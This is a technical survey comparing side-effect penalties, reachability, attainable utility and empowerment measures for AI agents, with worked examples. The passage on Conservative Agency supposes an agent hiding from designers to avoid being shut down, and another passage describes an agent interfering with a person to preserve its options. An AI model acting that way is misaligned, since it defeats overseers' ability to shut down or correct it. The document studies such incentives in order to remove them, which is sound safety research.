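Measuring first arrivals instead of time spent can reverse a ranking. Suppose one door opens onto a one-way gallery, where the agent passes through four rooms, one per step, and then stays in a fifth forever. Another door opens onto a hall with two rooms, and the agent can settle in either. At $\gamma = 0.9$, counting the starting state, total reachability is 4.69 for the gallery and 2.8 for the hall, although an agent in the gallery has no choices. The normalized values of the indicator goals add up to 1.9 for the hall and 1 for the gallery, which is the minimum and occurs exactly when every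 policy leads to the same occupancy. POWER under independent uniform rewards is also higher for the hall, at 0.67 compared with 0.5 for the gallery.

Someone who wants to visit as many rooms as possible might still prefer to count first arrivals. *ChronoSRL* (2026) trains agents to reach goals, using separate parts of its model to predict when the agent will first arrive in the goal region and how long it will spend there. It predicts both because first-arrival time alone doesn't distinguish an agent that arrives and then falls over from one that stays upright. The policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two.

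### Penalties built from differences in value

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and the attainable utility penalty as cases of one formula for the current state $s$ and the baseline state $s'$,

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big),$$

which they call a value-difference measure. To use it, a designer has to choose the sources of value $x$, their weights $w_x$, and a function $f$ that determines which changes count. For relative reachability, the sources are the states, $V_x$ is the reachability of state $x$, each weight is one over the number of states, and $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, so only losses count. For the attainable utility penalty, the sources are a chosen set of reward functions, $V_x$ is the optimal value for each, the weights are again equal, and $f(d) = |d|$, so gains count as well. The choices are independent, and a designer could just as well penalize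 all changes in reachability or only losses of attainable utility.

A room with two vases shows the effect of $f$. The agent can break either vase in one step or leave things as they are, which gives four states. With both vases intact and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities are 1 for the present state, 0.9 for each state with one broken vase, and 0.81 for the state with two. Breaking the first vase makes the two states in which it is intact unreachable, a loss of $1 + 0.9$. Averaged over the four states, this loss gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.475. Breaking the vase also raises the reachability of the two states in which it is broken, by $0.1 + 0.09$. Counting these gains raises the penalty to 0.52. Normalized indicator goals give the same numbers, because the agent can stay in any of the four states.

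*Conservative Agency* gives a reason to penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down if it does nothing. By hiding, it would keep abilities it would otherwise lose, so its attainable utilities would be higher than in the baseline. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent penalized for all changes may also avoid desirable ones.

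The version in *Conservative Agency*, which its authors call attainable utility preservation, compares actions instead of states. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and then acting optimally for auxiliary reward function $i$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

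Dividing by the total value available after doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. An action that reduces every auxiliary value to zero has a ratio of 1, so its penalty is $\lambda$. Relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues describe as a special case of their approach, is a special case of the value-difference family but not of this formula, because it counts only losses and only first arrivals.

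### Future tasks

These penalties take for granted that an agent should preserve its abilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar rule from the assumption that someone will give the agent another task in the same environment. The next task is to reach a goal state, every state is equally likely to be the goal, and the task ends on arrival. The last assumption makes the identity with reachability exact. Before it knows the next task, the agent receives an extra reward

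$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_y \mathrm{Reach}(s;y),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks, and $D(s)$ is the probability that the current task ends now, which is 1 in a terminal state and $1-\gamma$ elsewhere. The agent is therefore paid in proportion to its average reachability. If the starting state is the only possible future goal, the formula becomes a reward for being able to undo everything.

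Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, generalize this to other goals. In their model, a person tells the agent its true reward function with probability $p$ at each step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R^*(s)]$$

with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. The second term is average attainable utility, so the formula provides a reason to care about that quantity: it is what an agent can expect to achieve from $s$ if it learns its goal there. They describe the future-tasks approach as approximately the case in which the goal distribution is uniform over indicator goals. One difference is that a future task ends when the agent arrives, while an indicator goal in their model keeps paying.

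Rewarding reachability also gives the agent a reason to interfere with events that would reduce its options, such as a person eating food that some future task might require. In the smallest example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent moves by default from one state to another and cannot go back. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachability reward makes it prefer to stay in the first state unless the second is at least ten times as likely to be the future goal.

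To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues introduce an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents then head for the future goal, and the real agent earns its reward only once both have arrived. If they need $N$ and $N'$ steps, the value of the task is $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\max(N,N')}]$, so the real agent gains nothing by arriving first.

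When nothing is random, with $N = n$ and $N' = n'$, this value is the smaller of the two reachabilities, and

$$\min(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0).$$

The last term is the loss that relative reachability penalizes. Since the real agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$, maximizing the future-task value is the same as minimizing this loss, and Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two approaches create the same incentives. This argument requires a baseline that the agent cannot influence, but some penalties use the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. That state depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the agent can affect $\gamma^{n'}$.

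The two approaches also differ when outcomes are random. Suppose the real agent starts from the current state and the reference agent from the baseline state, and each reaches $y$ in one step with probability 1/2 and otherwise never reaches it. Both reachabilities are 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so relative reachability gives no penalty. But if the two attempts are independent, both agents reach $y$ only a quarter of the time, and the future-task value is 0.225. The real agent could double this to 0.45 by making its own success certain, so it again has an incentive to improve on the baseline. The incentive would disappear if the same coin toss decided both attempts. Krakovna and colleagues suggest exposing both agents to the same random events in this way, but they do not know how to do so outside a simulation.

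### What single-state goals leave out

When every action has a deterministic outcome, the reachabilities of the outcomes determine the whole menu, so indicator goals lose no information about it. When outcomes are uncertain, indicator goals can lose information. Adding the fourth lever, which never gives C, helped an agent that only wants to avoid C but left every reachability unchanged. Weighting the states differently would not reveal the improvement, because every weighted sum of reachabilities is also unchanged.

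Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover most complex ones. They point out that an agent that avoids breaking two vases can also perform a task that needs both. This works because "both vases intact" is itself a state of the room, which is usually not true of a sequence of events. In the two countries with north and south roads, each road and each town is equally reachable in both countries, but only in the second can a traveller take the north road to the western town. A designer could include the traveller's past route in the description of the state, but this would make the list of states much larger.

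Discounted reachability also accounts for how long a route takes, but not for reward lost along the way. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state one step away, where the step incurs a large negative reward. Weighting every state equally also doesn't reflect how much people care about each one, and they propose learning the weights from human feedback. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that penalties of this kind need some notion of value, because an agent that slightly changes the weather and an agent that causes a hurricane both have side effects.

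Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, list conditions that a measure of a person's capability to attain a goal should meet, and choose the simplest formula that meets them. The capability is 1 in any state that belongs to the goal $g$, which is a set of states, and elsewhere, unless the process has ended,

$$C^g(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C^g(s')\right],$$

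where $s'$ is the next state. They then observe that the result is a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. As with reachability, the recursion stops on arrival, but the expectation uses their model of the person's behavior instead of the best policy. If the right door leads home in one step and the wrong one leads to a dead end, a person who picks the right door 70% of the time has a capability of 0.63 at $\gamma = 0.9$, while the reachability of home is 0.9. For a person who always acts optimally and a goal that contains a single state, the two are equal.

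Allowing sets of states as goals solves the problem with the fourth lever, since "A or B" is now a goal and its undiscounted capability rises from 0.9 to 1 when that lever is added. But sets still cannot represent a preference for one acceptable outcome over another. Suppose a menu has six levers, one for each way of assigning the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to A, B and C. Three are then removed, leaving those that give A, B and C the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). The capability for every set is unchanged, because the best chance of getting any one outcome is still 0.6 and the best chance of getting either of any two is still 0.9. But a person who values A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0 could get an expected value of 0.75 from the full menu, and can get only 0.65 from the remaining levers.

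## Whether empowerment is attainable utility under some distribution of goals

Total reachability is attainable utility summed over single-state goals, but empowerment is not an average of attainable utility over any collection of goals. A world with two outcomes is enough to show this. If empowerment were such an average, the three families would share one formula and differ only in which goals they include.

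### Three menus with two outcomes

The two outcomes are A and B. Each lever on a menu gives B with some probability. By randomizing among levers, the agent can get B with any probability from the lowest, $l$, to the highest, $u$, so the menu can be represented by the interval $[l, u]$.

Suppose a goal pays $r_A$ for A and $r_B$ for B. If $r_B$ is larger, the agent does best with probability $u$, and if $r_A$ is larger, with probability $l$. Averaged over any goal distribution, attainable utility is

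$$c + a\,u - b\,l,$$

where $c$ is the average of $r_A$, $a$ is the average of $\max(r_B - r_A, 0)$ and $b$ is the average of $\max(r_A - r_B, 0)$. These three numbers depend on the goals but not on the menu. The rewards can be correlated or lopsided, as long as the averages are finite.

The menus $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ are mirror images, and each has an empowerment of 0.322 bits. A goal distribution that reproduced empowerment's ranking would have to tie them:

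$$c + 0.5a = c + a - 0.5b, \quad\text{so}\quad a = b.$$

But then the menu $[0.25, 0.75]$ gets $c + 0.75a - 0.25a = c + 0.5a$, which ties with the other two. Its empowerment is only 0.189 bits, the capacity of a lamp that shows the wrong colour a quarter of the time. So no fixed distribution over state rewards reproduces empowerment's ranking, let alone its values. Total reachability, $1 + u - l$, is the case $a = b = 1$.

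Other versions of empowerment don't help. The discounted version multiplies all three figures by $\gamma$, and a longer horizon or a channel to the whole trajectory leaves them unchanged, because the agent stays in whichever outcome it gets.

The third menu is what an agent has if a fair coin decides which of the first two it will get. If the agent knows its goal, the expected value of the toss is the average of the two menus' values, so a toss between two equally good menus is exactly as good as either. This is a form of the independence axiom of decision theory. But empowerment falls, because someone who sees only the outcome can no longer tell how much of it was due to the coin.

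When $a = b$, average attainable utility depends only on the width of the interval. Empowerment also depends on where the interval lies. The menus $[0, 0.1]$ and $[0.45, 0.55]$ are equally wide, but the first has 0.055 bits of empowerment and the second has 0.007, because an outcome that is impossible under one of the agent's options is much better evidence of which option the agent chose. The two measures can also rank menus in opposite orders. For example, $[0, 0.3]$ is narrower than $[0.3, 0.7]$ but has more empowerment, 0.177 bits against 0.119.

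### Goals as messages

The argument rules out a single goal distribution that works for every menu, but information theory provides a separate one for each menu.

Suppose the agent draws a message at random and pulls the lever that stands for it. An observer sees only the outcome and assigns a probability to each message. The observer's score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true message, divided by that message's probability beforehand. Mutual information is the average score of the best possible observer:

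$$I(M;Y) = \max_q\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(M \mid Y)}{p(M)}\right].$$

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) uses this formula to estimate empowerment from experience, with a neural network as the observer. Any observer's average score is a lower bound on the mutual information, and equals it when the observer applies Bayes' rule correctly.

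To turn this into attainable utility, let each message $m$ be a goal that pays $\log_2 \big(q(m \mid y)/p(m)\big)$ for outcome $y$. We also have to check that an agent with goal $m$ can do no better than pull the lever for $m$, since attainable utility assumes the best action. Write $P_a$ for the outcome distribution of lever $a$ and $\bar p$ for the average outcome distribution. By Bayes' rule the reward equals $\log_2 \big(P_m(y)/\bar p(y)\big)$, so lever $a$ earns on average

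$$D(P_a \,\|\, \bar p) - D(P_a \,\|\, P_m).$$

When the message distribution achieves capacity, the first term is at most the capacity for any lever and equals it for those the agent uses. The second term is never negative, and it is zero for lever $m$. So lever $m$ is the best choice for goal $m$ and yields exactly the capacity. For any single menu, empowerment is therefore average attainable utility under goals that the menu determines.

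For the three menus, let message "A" stand for the lever that most favours A, and message "B" for the lever that most favours B. The goals are:

| Menu | Probability of message "B" | "A" goal: reward for A, for B | "B" goal: reward for A, for B | Average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 0.5]$ | 0.4 | 0.32, $-\infty$ | −0.68, 1.32 | 0.322 |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | 0.6 | 1.32, −0.68 | $-\infty$, 0.32 | 0.322 |
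| $[0.25, 0.75]$ | 0.5 | 0.58, −1 | −1, 0.58 | 0.189 |

The first row has an infinite penalty because an agent sending "A" from that menu never produces B, so an observer who sees B assigns zero probability to "A". These goals are useless for the other two menus because an agent there cannot rule out B, so its average attainable utility would be minus infinity. The goals in the last row can be used on all three menus, but all three score 0.189, as the impossibility argument requires.

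*A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes the standard method for computing empowerment, which alternates between fitting the observer to the current message distribution and fitting the message distribution to the current observer. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary decision problem, the rewards are fixed before the agent chooses a policy, but here they depend on the policy. Leibfried and colleagues therefore had to prove separately that optimal values still exist when empowerment is added to an external reward.

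The message distribution and the observer both have to be refitted, but the message distribution matters less in this example. Ji and colleagues work out a case equivalent to $[0, 0.5]$, where the best probability for the riskier lever is 2/5. Two equally likely messages would give 0.311 bits instead of 0.322. They also show that this loss disappears if the message is a point on a continuous dial, because the agent can assign two-fifths of the dial to the riskier lever. The observer still has to be refitted to each state.

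Few agents want what these goals reward. Someone who turns a lamp red usually wants red light, and doesn't care whether an onlooker can work out which switch they used. Heitzig and Potham object that the randomized policy behind empowerment "has no real use", unlike the policies behind a goal-based measure, which a person can use to get something. Mohamed and Rezende see it as a way to explore the reachable states evenly, but their agent acts on a separate policy, which it plans by treating empowerment as the value of each state.

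### Total reachability as a ceiling

We can score the same guessing game more simply by having the observer name one message, which is either right or wrong. If there are $k$ levers and the agent is equally likely to pull any of them, the best guess is the lever most likely to give the outcome observed. This guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_y \max_a P(y \mid a).$$

The sum is the total undiscounted reachability of the outcomes. Since a blind guess is right with probability $1/k$, total reachability is the factor by which seeing the outcome improves the observer's chance of guessing correctly. It is 1.5 for all three menus above, because the observer's chance rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

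Heitzig and Potham prove that the logarithm of total reachability is at least empowerment for a one-shot choice by a perfectly rational person whose possible goals are the individual outcomes. A short proof uses the fact that empowerment is a radius. Let $m(y)$ be the greatest probability with which any lever gives $y$, let $T$ be the sum of $m(y)$ over all outcomes, and take $q(y) = m(y)/T$ as a centre. No lever gives $y$ with probability above $m(y)$, so $P(y \mid a)/q(y)$ is at most $T$, and every lever lies within $\log_2 T$ bits of this centre. Empowerment is the smallest radius that any centre allows, so it is at most $\log_2 T$.

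This logarithm is a known quantity in information theory, where its name is maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, introduced it to measure how much a side channel, such as the timing of keystrokes, gives away about a secret. A leak of $\ell$ bits means that seeing the output multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing any function of the secret by at most $2^\ell$, and that for some function the factor comes arbitrarily close to this. *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) gives their formula as

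$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Y) = \log \sum_y \max_{x} P(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ ranges over the secrets that have positive probability. With actions in place of secrets, this is the logarithm of total reachability. Issa and colleagues had already proved that maximal leakage is at least the mutual information for every distribution of the secret, and Heitzig and Potham's basic inequality follows at once.

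*Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) places maximal leakage in a family of information measures indexed by an order $\alpha$. Mutual information has order 1 and maximal leakage has order infinity, so empowerment and the logarithm of total reachability are capacities from the same family. Issa and colleagues explain that the two differ because Shannon capacity reflects only those functions of the input that an observer can reconstruct reliably, whereas maximal leakage includes any improvement in the observer's chance of guessing correctly.

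The ceiling equals empowerment if no two levers share a possible outcome, even when each lever's result is random. Suppose one lever gives A or B with equal probability, and another gives C or D with equal probability. Total reachability is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, so its logarithm is 1 bit, and empowerment is also 1 bit. When the levers' outcomes overlap, the ceiling can be far above empowerment. For the menu $[0.45, 0.55]$, the ceiling is $\log_2 1.1 = 0.138$ bits, 19 times the empowerment. This ratio grows without limit as the interval narrows around one half, so no constant multiple of empowerment is an upper bound on the logarithm of total reachability for every menu.

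By the inequality, a menu with an empowerment of $C$ bits has a total reachability of at least $2^C$, so an agent that wants a randomly chosen one of $m$ outcomes gets it with probability at least $2^C/m$. High total reachability, however, guarantees nothing about empowerment. A change that raises empowerment can also lower total reachability, as replacing $[0.3, 0.7]$ with $[0, 0.3]$ does.

The inequality can fail if its assumptions don't hold. Suppose a person has two buttons that reliably produce different results, but presses the intended one only 70% of the time. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives $\log_2 1.4 = 0.49$ bits, while empowerment, which doesn't account for such mistakes, is 1 bit. The inequality also needs the single step to be undiscounted, because discounting it would lower their measure but not one-step empowerment.

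Their recommended measure raises each capability to an exponent $\zeta$ before adding, and they favour $\zeta = 2$ because they want reliable control to count for more. With that exponent, the measure is not a ceiling on empowerment. For the two levers that toss between A and B and between C and D, it gives $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits, although empowerment is 1 bit. For general $\zeta$, they prove that the measure is a ceiling on a reduced empowerment, which subtracts $\zeta - 1$ times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known. The exponent also takes the measure outside the impossibility argument, which applies only to averages of attainable utility. With $\zeta = 2$, the three menus score 0.322, 0.322 and 0.170 bits, in the same order as their empowerment.

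Heitzig and Potham offer only a conjecture for worlds with many steps, and it concerns a measure that adds up one-step empowerment over time. The proof above works for discounted empowerment if we replace the levers with occupancies, with no other change. The ceiling is then the logarithm of a sum over all states, where each state contributes the largest share of time the agent can spend in it.

This ceiling can be close to the discounted empowerment. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the hall has a discounted empowerment of 0.9 bits and a ceiling of $\log_2 1.9 = 0.93$ bits. The gallery, where the agent has no choices, has 0 for both. The logarithm of total reachability is also a ceiling, because the reachability of a state is never less than the share of time an agent can spend there. But it is much looser, at 1.49 bits for the hall and 2.23 for the gallery.

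### A floor when rewards are independent and Gaussian

Ji and colleagues connect empowerment to a richer set of goals. They give every state an independent reward from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest version, a variance equal to the number of states. An agent has a set of skills, each of which is a policy, and once it learns the reward function it picks the best one. Let $J$ be the average, over reward functions, of the best skill's reward per unit of discounted time. They prove that

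$$J \geq \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x > 0} \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between skill and later state, in natural units. If the skills achieve capacity, $I$ is the discounted empowerment, and the floor comes to 0.34 for each bit. The best policy does at least as well as the best skill, so the floor also applies to average attainable utility under these rewards, multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

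Because rewards average zero, an agent with only one possible policy has $J = 0$. This avoids one objection to POWER, which is 0.5 for such an agent. The variance is chosen so that redescribing the world doesn't change $J$. If we split each state into two copies and divide the agent's time evenly between them, the larger variance exactly offsets the effect of averaging two independent rewards.

The proof has two steps. The first restricts the agent to choosing between one of its skills and the average behaviour of all of them. Both have an expected reward of zero, so the gain from choosing the better one is half the average size of the difference between their rewards, which grows with the distance between their occupancies. The second step shows that the mutual information can be large only if the skills' occupancies are, on average, far from the average occupancy. Ji and colleagues measure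 both quantities by the same squared distance, which lets them combine the two steps.

With two outcomes, $J$ is $0.80\,(u - l)$ if we leave out the starting state and let the skills cover the whole menu. The ceiling and the floor then compare as follows:

| Menu | Empowerment (bits) | Log of total reachability (bits) | $J$ | Floor on $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
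| $[0, 0.5]$ | 0.322 | 0.585 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| $[0.25, 0.75]$ | 0.189 | 0.585 | 0.40 | 0.065 |
| $[0.45, 0.55]$ | 0.007 | 0.138 | 0.080 | 0.002 |

$J$ is more than twice the floor even with perfect control, and about 30 times the floor with weak control. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated worlds, where the bound tightened as actions became more reliable and loosened as the number of outcomes grew. For example, with eight outcomes, each reached with certainty, $J$ is 4.0 and the floor is 1.03.

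They stress that the result is a bound and does not rank states, and they give an example. From one state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From another, it can aim at any of three outcomes, reaching its target with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.57), but the second has the higher $J$ (0.95 versus 0.80).

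However, this reversal depends on how they scale the rewards. They set the variance separately for each state's set of outcomes, at 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. If both states belong to one world with one goal distribution, the order changes. With a variance of 1 for every outcome, $J$ is 0.564 for the two sure outcomes and 0.550 for the three unreliable ones, which agrees with empowerment. A small change to the numbers restores their conclusion. With a hit rate of 0.8, as for the three levers in the dominance example, $J$ is 0.592, higher than for the two sure outcomes, while empowerment is 0.66 bits, still lower than for the two sure outcomes.

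The theorem therefore supports a modest version of the claim that empowerment is useful whatever the task. In a world with finitely many states and independent, equally variable rewards, an agent with many bits of empowerment can expect to do well once it learns its goal. The guarantee weakens or disappears if some differences between states matter much more than others. Even where it holds, the more empowered of two states can have less attainable utility.

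### The reward of an imperfect chooser

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* contains an earlier theorem, which its authors believed to be the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward. It concerns effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states, added up over time with a discount. The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of taking that action. A person with $\beta = 0$ acts at random, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The theorem states that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

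$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment and $\mathcal{J}$ is the value the person achieves, averaged over goals. It assumes that the person can reach every state from every other, and that the goal distribution is spread evenly over the states with an average reward of zero.

If the theorem were true, an assistant that increased a person's influence would also raise a lower bound on that person's reward. The argument starts from the claim that, over a long enough horizon, the person's actions give information about the distant future only through what they reveal about the goal. So effective empowerment is at most the information the actions carry about the goal. A lemma then shows that an error-prone person's actions reveal little, because if the values of the available actions lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of the choice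 is at most $(\beta/e)^2$ below its maximum.

The next step multiplies this limit by the square of the value the person achieves, which the lemma doesn't justify. Suppose there are two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the goal is equally likely to favour either. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks the better action 73% of the time, and the choice carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal. This is within the lemma's limit of 0.135 but above the next step's limit of 0.072.

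The theorem itself also fails in a simple world. At each step, a person chooses which of two rooms to be in next, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and rewards are scaled, as in the theorem, so that total value stays bounded. A single step then affects total value so little that the person chooses almost at random. The average value achieved is about 0.0008, and the right side of the inequality is about 0.0003. But each choice still determines the next room, so the left side, the square root of effective empowerment, is about 0.07.

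Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 makes the failure worse, because the left side shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ while the right side shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$. The proof compares the two sides only in the limit, where both are zero in this world.

The appendix also assumes that values lie between 0 and 1, which is inconsistent with rewards that average zero. Adding a constant to the rewards to keep values in that range would raise the person's average value to about 0.5 and make the inequality true in the two rooms. But a person who chose rooms by tossing a coin would also get 0.5, so the inequality would no longer connect influence to anything the person gains by choosing.

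## Worked cases with chance and noisy control

If every action has a guaranteed result, a menu with more outcomes scores higher on all three measures. When results are random, the measures can disagree, even in a one-shot choice. The table compares three noisy menus with the sure pair, a menu of two guaranteed outcomes. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and reachability is undiscounted.

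| Menu | Empowerment (bits) | Total reachability | Average attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure pair | 1 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 1,024 targets, each hit with probability 0.2 | 1.28 | 204.8 | 0.599 |
| Four targets, each hit with probability 0.55 | 0.29 | 2.2 | 0.620 |
| Two coin tosses, each between two outcomes of its own | 1 | 2 | 0.617 |

On the two menus with targets, each lever aims at one outcome, and a miss gives one of the menu's other outcomes at random. Someone who wants one of the sure pair's outcomes does best with the sure pair, and someone who wants an outcome that only the noisy menu offers does best with the noisy menu. The dominance order therefore doesn't rank the sure pair against any noisy menu, so the measures can disagree.

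### A thousand unreliable targets

Empowerment and total reachability both rank the 1,024 targets above the sure pair, but average attainable utility ranks them below it. Total reachability is the easiest to compute, since 1,024 chances of 0.2 add up to 204.8.

For empowerment, the levers are all alike, so the agent conveys the most information by pulling them equally often. Every outcome is then equally likely, and the outcome has $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of entropy. Someone who knows which lever the agent pulled is still unsure whether it hit (0.72 bits) and, in the 80% of cases where it missed, where it landed ($\log_2 1023$ bits). This remaining uncertainty averages 8.72 bits, so empowerment is $10 - 8.72 = 1.28$ bits.

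To maximize its reward, the agent pulls the lever for its favourite outcome, which is worth 0.999 on average. The lever misses with probability 0.8, and the agent then gets an ordinary outcome worth 0.4995 on average. The expected reward is therefore $0.2 \times 0.999 + 0.8 \times 0.4995 = 0.599$.

The disagreement arises from the number of attempts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that channel capacity describes coding over repeated uses. Over a long run of pulls, an agent with the 1,024 targets could send an observer close to 1.28 bits per pull with hardly any errors, by spreading its message over many pulls so that the hits make up for the misses. With the sure pair it could send only 1 bit per pull. But a person who wants a particular one of the 1,024 targets and has only one pull will miss four times out of five, and coding can't improve those odds.

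More targets widen the gap. With about a million targets ($2^{20}$) and the same hit rate, empowerment rises to 3.28 bits. Average attainable utility stays below 0.6, because even a perfect target would add only 0.2 to the 0.4 from misses.

Whether the sure pair is better depends on how choosy the agent is. Suppose rewards are pass-or-fail instead of uniform, and each outcome is acceptable with probability $q$, independently of the others. The sure pair contains an acceptable outcome with probability $2q - q^2$. The noisy menu almost always contains one to aim at, unless $q$ is tiny. The agent hits it with probability 0.2, and a miss is acceptable with probability of about $q$, so the agent succeeds with probability of about $0.2 + 0.8q$. The two menus are equally good when $q$ is 0.2, the same as the hit rate. The sure pair is better for an agent that would accept more than a fifth of all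 outcomes, and the noisy menu is better for a pickier one.

Total reachability adds up attainable utility over goals that each accept only one outcome, so it measures power for the pickiest possible agents. If the goal is one of the 1,024 outcomes, chosen at random, an agent can reach it 20% of the time with the noisy menu and at most 0.2% of the time with the sure pair.

### How reliable control has to be

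The same calculation works for any number of targets $k$ and any hit rate $p$, as long as aiming helps and misses spread evenly over the other targets. Total reachability is $kp$. Average attainable utility is

$$\frac{k}{k+1} \cdot \frac{1+p}{2},$$

and empowerment is

$$\log_2 k - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2(k-1),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. The table gives the hit rate at which each measure scores the targets the same as the sure pair.

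| Number of targets | Total reachability | Average attainable utility | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

With four targets, a hit rate of 0.55 is high enough for total reachability but too low for average attainable utility and empowerment. Each lever gives every outcome with a probability of at least 0.15. Pulling a lever is therefore like getting the target 40% of the time and a uniformly random one of the four outcomes the other 60%. This makes average attainable utility $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.62$. Empowerment falls more, because knowing which lever was pulled still leaves 1.71 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty about the outcome.

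Total reachability ranks the four targets higher because it counts two 50% chances the same as one certainty. Heitzig and Potham adopt a reliability axiom that rules out this equivalence and also penalizes the two coin tosses.

At hit rates between 0.67 and 0.81, empowerment is the only measure that is higher for the sure pair than for the four targets. At 0.7, for example, the four targets have a total reachability of 2.8 and an average attainable utility of 0.68, but only 0.64 bits of empowerment.

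When there are few targets, empowerment requires the highest hit rate to rank them above the sure pair, but from 38 targets on, average attainable utility requires a higher one. Each additional target makes a miss less likely to land on any given outcome, so a hit becomes stronger evidence of which lever the agent pulled. The best available reward, meanwhile, is already close to 1, so more targets can hardly raise it. However many targets there are, average attainable utility never ranks them above the sure pair at hit rates below one third.

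These menus are chosen to make the measures disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 menus at random, in 1,000 groups of 50. Each menu had eight actions and five outcomes, and every set of probabilities was equally likely. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and its upper bound, the logarithm of total reachability, averaged 1.228 bits. They compared the rankings within each group using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Tau was 0.58 between empowerment and a score that always rises with total reachability, so empowerment and total reachability ranked about 79% of pairs the same way and about 21% in opposite ways.

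### Chance that does not blur the choice

On the menu of two coin tosses, one lever gives A or B with equal probability and the other gives C or D. Anyone who sees the outcome knows which lever the agent pulled, so empowerment is 1 bit, as it is for the sure pair. Mutual information is symmetric, and writing it in the other direction makes the reason clearer:

$$I(A;O) = H(A) - H(A \mid O).$$

Empowerment is reduced only by the uncertainty about the action $A$ that remains once the outcome $O$ is known. For the two coin tosses, this uncertainty is zero, even though the outcome of each toss is random.

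*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states an agent can bring about, and notes that empowerment is greatest when no two actions share a possible outcome. In a small example with two actions, the effective number is 2 in a state where the actions' results differ, 1.71 where the results overlap, and 1 where they are the same. The effective number is also 2 for the coin tosses, although any of four states can follow, so it would be better described as a number of distinguishable actions than of successor states.

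Total reachability doesn't change either, but average attainable utility falls from 0.667 to 0.617. Each lever is now worth the average of two rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward is. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the average of two uniform rewards is below $x$, the better lever is worth

$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - F(x)^2\right) dx = \frac{37}{60}.$$

If each lever instead picks evenly among 100 outcomes of its own, average attainable utility drops to 0.516, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no choice, while empowerment stays at 1 bit and total reachability at 2. With this kind of chance, average attainable utility can rank two cases in the opposite order from both other measures even when there are few outcomes. Three levers that each pick evenly among three outcomes of their own have 1.58 bits of empowerment and a total reachability of 3, both higher than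 for the sure pair, but a lower average attainable utility of 0.64.

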